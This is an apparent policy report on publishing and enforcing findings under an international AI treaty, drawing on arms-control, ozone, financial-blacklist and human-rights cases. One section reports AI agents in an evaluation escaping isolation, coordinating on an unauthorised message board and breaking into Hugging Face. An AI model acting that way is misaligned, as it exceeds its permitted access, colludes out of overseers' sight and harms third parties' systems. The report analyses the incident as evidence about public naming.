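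If an AI treaty obliged its agency to publish all its evidence, intelligence services would presumably share less with it. In the compliance condition, publication might therefore raise the total penalty (*R*) but lower the probability of detection and response (*p*). If, for example, *R* rose from 10 to 12 but *p* fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the expected penalty for cheating would fall from 9 to 8.4, and the treaty would deter cheating less.

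### What compliance data gives away

The inspected side's secrets matter too. A cluster that trains a prohibited model may also run commercial products and military software. Daley warns that a monitor checking such a cluster could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its work.

Even summary data can reveal a lot. A series of compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts can combine these with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. They can also store the data and reanalyze it later with better AI, so nobody can know at publication how much it will eventually reveal.

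Take a finding that a company used 20,000 H100 chips for 30 days to perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could have performed about 5.2 × 10^25 at most. Anyone can divide one number by the other and learn that the company gets about 40% of the theoretical maximum out of its chips, which is a valuable commercial secret. If the agency publishes only the total, readers can still see that the run was 21 times MIRI's cap, but they cannot do the division. (They might manage it anyway if satellite images let them estimate the number of chips.)

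Daley's remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate whether a state is complying from everything else they might learn, using technical means as well as promises to ignore the rest. The inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Without filterability, states that fear spying restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads others to demand more access. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

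Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They suggest running checks on confidential data, without exposing it, in a data centre that both sides have verified. They think that this, combined with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres, could make rules on AI development verifiable within a few years. This arrangement would also make short public findings more credible, because both sides could trust how the agency reached them even though the data stayed secret.

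### How much to publish

An agency doesn't have to choose between silence and releasing everything.

| Format | Who might believe it | How the accused can reply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Governments and voters who already trust the agency | With a general denial | Sceptics have no reasons to examine |
| Verdict with a confidence level | Officials deciding how strongly to respond | By pointing to the remaining doubt | The number may look more precise than it is |
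| Redacted technical report | Outside experts, journalists and legislators | By answering specific claims, perhaps at the cost of its own secrets | Readers may combine the details with other data |
| Full data | Anyone able to repeat the analysis | With a complete technical rebuttal | It exposes intelligence sources and laboratory methods |

A verdict published without evidence may be enough if the agency has authority. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional view that formal rulings increase reputational damage because an authoritative body decides whether a state broke its promise and announces its finding. This works less well for a new agency, and hardly at all when one of two rivals issues the verdict, because the public would have to decide which government to believe.

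A confidence level lets governments match their response to the evidence, whatever standard of proof the treaty sets. By publishing one, the agency also admits that it makes mistakes. If it publishes 20 findings at 90% confidence and has judged its own accuracy correctly, about two of them will be wrong, and an accused government will say that the finding against it is one of those two.

One reason to publish some technical detail is that it makes a violation harder to excuse. Morse and Pratt (2019) studied Sweden and Israel after both were accused of breaking rules against torture. They find that an accused state first denies the violation or calls it an accident, then plays down its seriousness or promises to follow the rules in future. If a report gave only a verdict on an AI training run, a state's claim that the violation was an accident would be hard to disprove. That claim would be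 much harder to maintain if the report included a finding that operators had disconnected the monitoring equipment before the run began. Technical detail would also help an innocent state, which could use it to show that the equipment had failed a month earlier.

Daley suggests that when experts test a verification system for weaknesses, a trusted panel could keep the methods confidential and release the conclusions with their range of uncertainty. The same approach would suit most findings of a violation. The agency could publish its verdict, how confident it is, and a short redacted report, while experts cleared by the parties examined the rest. The full data seems too dangerous to publish routinely, since future violators could use it to avoid detection.

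The accused state should get the draft report before publication, with as much of the evidence as the agency can show without exposing its sources. A few days would be enough to correct a wrong chip count or request more redactions. The agency would then publish the state's reply in the same document, and the state could release more of its own data. A state should not be able to stop publication by refusing to answer.

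The parties cannot make people forget a published finding, even after lifting sanctions. If the agency discovers a mistake, it should correct it as prominently as it made the accusation. It should also announce when a violator has returned to compliance. In Guzman's model, a state with a bad reputation can improve it by complying when others expected it to cheat, but only if those others learn that it complied.

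## Whether public naming has changed what states do

If two great powers signed an AI treaty and neither could shut down the other's chips, reputation might be the main reason they complied. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) makes this assumption about an agreement between the NATO countries and China, where material penalties would be minor and the signatories would comply mostly to protect their reputations. Governments, scientists and international bodies have publicized others' violations for decades, and the results give some idea of whether concern for reputation is enough to make states comply.

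It is hard to know what a violator would have done without public naming, because in almost every case it also faced other kinds of pressure, and sometimes it had started to change its behavior before it was named.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help run a nationwide missile defence. The radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

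The motive seems to have been to save money. Citing two former Soviet arms control experts, Michael Krepon explains in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that a legal site in the far north would have had harsh weather and no infrastructure. The Soviet defence ministry chose an easier site inland and prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

The United States spotted the radar in 1983 and first raised it privately in the Standing Consultative Commission. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress the report on Soviet violations that it had required by law. In the published findings, which covered seven issues, the administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation (Reagan Library 1984).

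The Soviet Union denied the charge and made similar ones against the United States. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) adds that relations were already so bad that nothing could really make them worse. A government in that position has little reputation to protect, at least with its accuser.

Soviet officials were more candid among themselves. In a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. But the leadership wanted something in return for giving it up. In November 1987 six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memo on what to offer the Americans, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, which the university has also published. One idea was to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its own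 radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

The United States could also withhold new arms agreements. At a meeting in Geneva in 1988, it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, and threatened to call the radar a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Within weeks, the two foreign ministers were privately discussing how to get rid of it. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a secret memo from Nitze and Timbie to Secretary of State George Shultz, listed two antennas and two buildings that the Soviet Union would have to destroy. In return, the two governments might issue a joint statement saying they were satisfied with the ABM Treaty.

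In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to take the radar down without conditions. Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October, and American officials saw the first signs of dismantling the following May, according to The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

So the violator did comply, five years and nine months after the public accusation if one counts to the admission, and more than six if one counts to the dismantling. Shevardnadze gave parliament three reasons. Removing the radar would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to an agreement on strategic arms, and give Moscow the legal and moral right to demand answers about the American radars. Only the last has much to do with reputation. (Shevardnadze also claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station, which is hard to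 square with the 1986 note.)

The accusation stayed the same from 1984 to 1989, while the Soviet leadership changed. Krepon's explanation is that Gorbachev "wanted and needed" a treaty to reduce strategic forces, and the radar was an obstacle. That seems right to me, but it doesn't explain why the radar was an obstacle.

Publicity may have helped by limiting what the United States itself could do. Once Reagan had made the charge publicly, even prominent American supporters of arms control, such as Robert McNamara and George Kennan, agreed that the radar was a violation. A president would then have struggled to get a new treaty through the Senate while the radar stood, which would have made the American threat easier to believe. Publicity also had a drawback. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought that Krasnoyarsk had become a matter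 of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets determined not to make one.

Reagan's 1984 report also accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed it. The two accusations had the same accuser, target and date, but the radar was an enormous unfinished building that satellites could photograph, while the weapons programme was easy to hide. That makes the weapons programme the closer comparison for a secret AI training run.

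### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia probably began developing one, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, so each test looked legal by itself.

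The United States tried private talks first. The Congressional Research Service (2014) dates the first discussions with Russia to May 2013, about a year and a half after the Obama administration briefed Congress. In July 2014 the State Department published its finding that Russia was violating the treaty, but did not name the missile or release any evidence. Russia denied the charge, complained about the lack of detail and accused the United States of violations of its own.

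Russia continued developing the missile after the public accusation. It had finished testing by 2015 and evidently began deployment in December 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) counts more than 30 engagements with Russian officials over the whole dispute.

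Publishing more detail did change Russia's story. Russia had denied for more than four years that the missile existed. After the United States released the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged it but claimed that it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away because nobody can judge a missile's range from its canister. This is some support for publishing technical detail, since doing so ended Russia's denial that the missile existed, but Russia still denied that the missile broke the treaty.

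The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying such missiles, although Western governments believed it had already deployed some. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Later that month it began a series of 9M729 strikes on Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A Ukrainian official counted 23 launches from August to the end of October, in addition to two in 2022. A military source said that one missile had flown over 1,200 kilometres; Russia had denied it could fly even half that far. The Jerusalem Post carried a report of at least four more launches on 17 February 2026.

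Russia deployed the missile even though the United States knew what it was doing and had said so publicly, so detection wasn't the problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts the INF Treaty's verification among the systems with no known major failures, because those systems caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted.

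The United States was the accuser over both Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729, so the lack of a neutral source cannot explain why one case ended well and the other badly. The difference probably lies in what the accused government wanted. Krepon speculates that the Russian General Staff had always resented the INF Treaty and that Putin shared this view. Coats similarly thought that Russia wanted to build its own force quietly while the United States remained constrained. Washington also had more leverage in the 1980s, when it could refuse to sign a treaty that Gorbachev needed. It had nothing comparable to withhold in 2014, and did not announce economic measures against the missile's makers until December 2017, a year after deployment.

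Matters got worse faster under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying, because it had refused inspections and meetings. Russia suspended its participation the next month. Wasil and colleagues note that this was the first formal American accusation under the treaty, and that the two sides had settled disputes under the earlier START I through confidential channels. Inspections had already stopped before the report, however, and Putin blamed the suspension on Western support for Ukraine, which is a better explanation than the public accusation.

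### CFC-11

The strongest environmental case concerns CFC-11, a chemical whose production the Montreal Protocol banned worldwide from 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen since 2012, probably because someone was making the chemical again.

The accusation became more specific in stages. Later in 2018 a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, reported that its undercover investigators had found 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 atmospheric scientists traced at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as described in NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Two more *Nature* papers in February 2021 showed that emissions had come back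 down. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these estimates, here in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the increase | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| From 2014 (to 2018 for the world, to 2017 for eastern China) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The error ranges for global emissions overlap, but the change between years is more certain than the levels. Part of the uncertainty is about how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, which affects every year's estimate in much the same way. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, put the fall from 2018 to 2019 at 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000.

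China acted after the publicity. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, a Chinese embassy spokesperson wrote that the authorities had investigated 19 foam companies, found CFC-11 at one and were still examining six. They had also found two illegal producers. China Daily reported that the environment ministry checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018. In the summer of 2019 the ministry sent out eleven inspection teams, and an unannounced visit to one company, Minghe, revealed that it had illegally bought and used 849.5 tons of CFC-11, according to Cooling Post. Montzka and colleagues think the fall in emissions probably came from stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. They rule out the pandemic because emissions fell before it slowed the economy.

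There are three reasons for caution, and the most serious is timing. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) also reports emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11. Emissions of both fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, so production probably declined during 2017 and 2018, and some of that decline may have come before the first *Nature* paper. In the January before that paper came out, China's environment ministry had also issued a document stressing strict controls on ozone-depleting substances, according to Dialogue Earth.

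The inspectors also found surprisingly little unreported production. Montzka and colleagues estimate that it averaged 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year worldwide between 2013 and 2018. Minghe's 849.5 tons would be about 3% of one year's production at the low end of that range. The inspections may have scared many producers who were never caught into stopping, or those producers may have stopped for other reasons.

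Finally, eastern China accounted for only about 60% of the global fall, plus or minus 30%. On the central estimates, some 7,000 tonnes of the fall happened in places that scientists have not identified. Producers there might have stopped because they saw what was happening in China, but they weren't responding to being named.

Even so, publication probably helped. The inspections of late 2018 followed the *Nature* paper and the undercover investigation. The investigators had told the authorities which companies to visit. Montzka called the episode a major test that the protocol "appears to have passed", according to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado.

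It was also a fairly easy test. The violators were companies making and using a cheap chemical, apparently against the wishes of the central government, which already had laws against it. Beijing could enforce those laws without giving up anything it valued. The evidence would also have been hard to dismiss as an American accusation, because the results from the American monitoring network agreed with those from an independent international one.

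Production stopped, but foam and other products worldwide still hold an extra 90,000–725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that the companies had already made, and it will leak out for years. An AI treaty would have a similar problem with a model that was fully trained before the publicity began.

### The financial lists

The best evidence that public naming can harm a state comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its standards are not legally binding and it cannot impose fines, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses under its monitoring and a "black list" of those it considers the highest risk.

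In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime as the FATF recommends. Listed countries did so faster, and the effect of listing depended on how closely a country was tied to international markets. Thailand, for example, passed a new law in 2013, the year after the FATF moved it to a more serious category.

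Morse argues that listing works because banks and investors punish the listed country. A bank that lends to a listed country has to make extra checks and runs a higher risk of trouble with its own regulator, so it lends less or charges more, even if it doesn't disapprove of the country.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the size of the penalty in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A loss that large gives a government a strong reason to change its lax banking laws, since doing so could get it off the list.

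Some of that estimate may reflect the weak institutions of the countries the FATF lists, which give investors a separate reason to stay away. Statistical controls can account only for measured differences between countries. Morse's result is better evidence that countries changed their laws than that terrorist financing fell, because passing a law is easier than catching money launderers.

Besides publishing its lists, the FATF can call on its members to take countermeasures in the worst cases, which gives banks another reason to leave a listed country early. An AI agency that copied the lists without any rules for how banks, insurers or cloud companies should treat listed countries would probably have much less effect.

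The lists have also mostly named small and middle-sized economies. Investors can avoid Thailand at little cost, but avoiding the United States or China would hurt nearly all of them.

### Human rights and climate

Human rights are a harder test of public naming, because governments that torture or kill their opponents usually have strong reasons to continue. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton analysed data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, including public criticism by the United Nations, non-governmental organisations and the news media. Governments often protected political rights better after being criticised, but many continued or increased acts of terror such as killings and torture.

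Hafner-Burton gives two explanations. A government may be able to change its election laws but not control its police. Or it may make one improvement to satisfy its critics and use violence to cancel out the effect, for example by holding an election and terrorising the opposition.

The second explanation is a concern for anyone designing an AI agency, because a government criticised for late declarations could start filing them on time while moving its most sensitive training to an undeclared site. An agency that measured only declarations would count this as a success.

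These results are observational, so they may not show what shaming caused. Critics focus on the worst governments, and sometimes speak up because they can see that conditions are deteriorating, which can make shaming look harmful even when it isn't. Hafner-Burton controlled for other causes of abuse, but no set of controls is likely to capture everything the critics knew.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who hears the criticism. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz ran several in the United States for *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022). They described situations involving the Paris Agreement on climate change, which has no penalties, and varied whether foreign countries shamed the violator. Foreign shaming increased Americans' support for compliance.

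Public naming worked best when the country had partly kept its promises, and less well when it had done nothing. A country that had partly complied could still weaken the effect by defending its record. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, which fits poorly with the theory that governments listen mainly to their friends. Democrats responded to the criticism more than Republicans did.

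This is good evidence that shaming can change what some voters think, but it doesn't show that shaming changes what governments do. The survey respondents didn't have to pay more for fuel or face a rival about to overtake them. The findings are also about Americans, and a Chinese citizen might never hear the criticism, or might hear it only alongside the government's reply.

### OpenAI's agents

AI has one prominent recent case of public naming, but it concerns a company rather than a state. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised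 message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit followed METR's report, but the report may not have caused it, because the attack had a victim and a company that breaks into someone else's computers can expect legal action anyway. The US Federal Trade Commission also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News, so regulators' attention was not limited to the subject of METR's investigation.

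A lawsuit is not a change in behaviour, either. Crediting METR's report with making OpenAI safer would require knowing which safeguards OpenAI added, when it decided to add them, and whether it would have added them after the attack even without the report.

The case is weaker still as evidence about states. California can sue OpenAI and force it to obey the judgment, but no one can do that to the United States or China over a training run. At most, the case suggests that publicizing a company's conduct could help where its home government is willing to act, much as the undercover investigation of Chinese foam companies did.

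### What separates the successes from the failures

Four conditions might explain the pattern: market consequences, a low cost of compliance, a neutral source and an audience at home.

| Case | Market consequences | Cost of complying | Source | Audience at home | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | None | Low by 1989 | A rival | Small until late | Admission and dismantling |
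| 9M729 | Small and late | High | A rival | Weak | Deployment, then combat use |
| CFC-11 | Small for the state | Low for the state | Scientists and campaigners | Unclear | Emissions fell |
| FATF lists | Large | Fairly low | An intergovernmental body | Banks and businesses | New laws |
| Human rights | Varied | Often high | Mixed | Often suppressed | Some rights improved, some abuses grew |

The ratings are rough judgements, and five rows are too few to separate the effects of four conditions. But of the four, how much the state stood to lose by complying best matches the outcomes. The loss was small, or had become small, wherever the state did what its critics wanted. It was large for the 9M729 and for much of the abuse that Hafner-Burton studied. Krasnoyarsk is useful evidence because the loss changed over time. In 1984 the Soviet Union would have had to give up a radar it wanted. By 1989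 it had stopped construction, and keeping the site was holding up an agreement it wanted more.

Market consequences seem to help a lot where they exist, and the FATF lists are the only case where their economic cost has been measured. They aren't necessary, though, since the Soviet Union faced none over the Krasnoyarsk radar and still eventually gave way. A neutral source probably made the CFC-11 findings harder to dismiss, but it isn't necessary either, because the Soviet Union gave way to an accusation from its main rival, the United States.

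The evidence that public naming works through domestic opinion is the weakest. Shevardnadze went to parliament only after Gorbachev had promised to dismantle the radar, so Soviet public opinion can't have forced the decision. Tingley and Tomz show that public opinion can shift, but that is only a first step needed for this kind of pressure to work.

None of this is encouraging for a cap on frontier AI between the United States and China. Either government would give up a great deal by complying if it believed that a larger model would give it a decisive lead. The two countries are also rivals, and both are too big for markets to avoid easily. Finke adds that reputation is valuable mainly if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, and considers this uncertain. A government that expected its secret model to make it less dependent on trade would have less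 to fear from being caught.

Publication looks more promising for minor duties, such as filing chip inventories, licensing companies and reporting incidents. These duties take little effort, and in most countries the violator would be a company or a slow ministry.

### Evidence that would settle it for AI

The CFC-11 case is ambiguous partly because nobody knows when the factories stopped. An AI agency could avoid this problem by recording when it first told a state about a suspected violation, when it published the finding and when the state's conduct changed. If most states complied after the private notice but before publication, the threat of publicity might still have helped, but the agency would know that it rarely had to publish.

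It could also run an experiment on minor violations. Suppose 100 chip inventories are late. The agency chooses 50 at random to publicise after 30 days, and handles the other 50 privately until day 90. If 40 of the publicised states file during those 60 days and only 30 of the others do, publicity has raised the rate from 60% to 80%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty at most. States might object to being experimented on, but a lottery is no less fair than letting diplomats choose whom to embarrass. (With fewer than 100 late inventories, which seems likely for a new treaty, the agency would have to pool several years.)

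Researchers could study market reactions before any treaty exists by comparing AI companies' borrowing costs, insurance premiums and large contracts before and after independent investigators publish findings about them, using similar companies as a control. If a serious finding has no visible effect on a company that depends on investors, one seems unlikely to affect a government. To test how domestic audiences react, researchers could tell randomly chosen people in several countries about the same violation, attributing the accusation to a rival government in one version and to an international agency in another. Such a survey would be difficult to run in China, and the answers would be difficult to trust.

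These methods can't show whether public naming would work in the most important case, a secret training run far above the cap. No agency would choose at random whether to expose one, and with luck there would be too few to analyse. Internal records might eventually help, as the Soviet memos did for Krasnoyarsk, but those memos became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI treaty would have to be designed before anyone had such evidence.

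## Whether treaty sanctions have held, especially against powerful states

Several treaties contain formal penalties, and governments have invoked some of them against serious violators. The penalties have worked best when the violator was weak or had little at stake. Powerful states have usually been able to block a penalty, ignore it or leave the treaty, and some have also blocked penalties against their allies.

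### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The nuclear inspection system has the longest record of referring violators to a higher authority. Under Article XII of the IAEA statute and the UN Charter, a case goes through four steps:

1. The inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board, which has 35 member countries, votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. If it is, the Board calls on the state to put matters right.
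3. The Board reports the case to the UN Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members.
4. The Security Council decides what to do. Sanctions need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States.

The Board's own penalties are weak. It can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of materials. The General Conference of all member states can suspend a violator's privileges, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority. Only the Council or individual countries can impose penalties that would hurt a government determined to build a bomb.

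John Carlson (2022), of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, counted six states that the IAEA had reported to the UN Security Council for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya were cooperating by the time they were reported, and Iraq was already under sanctions. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea, but Russia and China opposed any action on Syria's suspected reactor. The IAEA Board of Governors also has some discretion over whether to find a state in non-compliance. It did not find South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the Board considered the breaches very serious.

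### Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran, including the enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, with Russia and China abstaining. In February 2006 it voted 27–3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour after a compromise with the Western powers, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

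Between December 2006 and June 2010, the UN Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran. Iran kept enriching uranium and expanded from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. In the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed to put most of them in storage, give up about 98% of its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief.

The deal is hard to credit to the UN sanctions alone, because much else had changed. The United States and the European Union had imposed far heavier sanctions on Iran's oil and banks from 2012, Iranians had elected a president who wanted a settlement, and Washington had accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. The UN resolutions probably made it easier for other countries to join the pressure, but they clearly did not stop the programme by themselves.

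The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. The deal contained no penalty for doing so. Iran's main recourse was to stop keeping its own promises, which it began to do in 2019.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, but the 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a penalty for Iran, called snapback, that they could not block. Any remaining participant in the deal could report "significant non-performance" to the Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback after leaving the deal, and nearly every other Council member refused to recognise the attempt.

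On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) cites Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium particles and missing material from undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. Israel had been preparing for months, so the finding is very unlikely to have caused the attack. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors and blamed the bombing, which makes it very hard to tell what the finding alone would have achieved.

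Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. China and Russia proposed extending the sanctions relief for six months, but their resolution failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). It had so little support that no veto was needed to block it. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force from 27 September 2025, as the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records.

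Snapback restored the sanctions over the objections of two permanent members, as its designers intended, but it did not get every state to apply them. Russia and China say that snapback never took effect. In September 2026 the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts, and Russia's ambassador rejected any attempt to revive it, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Iran goes further and argues that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, as Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* explains.

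The Board had still not sent its own finding to the Council. The statute makes the report mandatory, but according to the UK government, the Board put it off at five meetings in a row to give Iran more time. It voted for the report on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China supported the 2006 referral but opposed this one, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely for that reason. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral imposes no sanctions by itself.

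Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. In the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only once the attacks and threats stop. The Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents access, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections*.

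### North Korea's exit

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party leave on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Dealing preventively with NPT withdrawal* quotes the clause.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the notice 89 days later, following talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and would leave the treaty the next day, because only one day of the 90-day notice period remained.

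Some other parties objected, according to Bunn and Timerbaev. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* notes that the Security Council never decided whether the withdrawal was valid. The Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea until after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, three years and nine months after the withdrawal.

China and Russia voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea up to December 2017. They vetoed another round in May 2022, and in March 2024 a Russian veto shut down the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions. Those sanctions remain legally in force, but as with Iran, a country that cannot repeal sanctions can still make them harder to enforce.

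North Korea was cheating while it was still a party to the NPT, and a government willing to accept years of sanctions might have expelled the inspectors even if the treaty had no exit clause. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the clause is why North Korea got the bomb. But the clause did give North Korea a legal argument, and it gave other governments something to discuss besides the violation.

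### Syria's lost vote

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has no permanent members with vetoes, which made a difference in Syria's case.

Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions over Syria's use of chemical weapons in February 2017. Later that year Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN–OPCW team that had been identifying who was responsible for attacks. OPCW members then voted 82–24 to set up a new team within the OPCW, and in 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, but Syria did not.

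On 21 April 2021 the members of the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and got 85%. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the council or hold office in the organisation. It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights.

The penalty held, but it was tiny compared with what the Syrian government thought was at stake in the civil war, and little suggests that it changed anything. Serious cooperation began after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 and the new leaders let inspectors in. The case shows that a majority can punish a powerful state's ally if the treaty lets a majority decide, though here there was almost nothing it could take away.

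### Kyoto and Canada

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a penalty that looked strict. A country that exceeded its emissions limit for 2008–2012 would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. Canada's limit was about 2.8 billion tonnes over the five years, and it emitted about 3.5 billion. The excess of 0.7 billion would have reduced its next allowance by 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 billion tonnes.

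A 30% surcharge over five years equals an interest rate of about 5.4% a year, so for a government short of emissions permits, the penalty worked like a fairly ordinary loan. The government could also negotiate its next limit and ask for one loose enough to absorb the penalty. If it refused to accept a new limit, there was nothing to deduct the penalty from.

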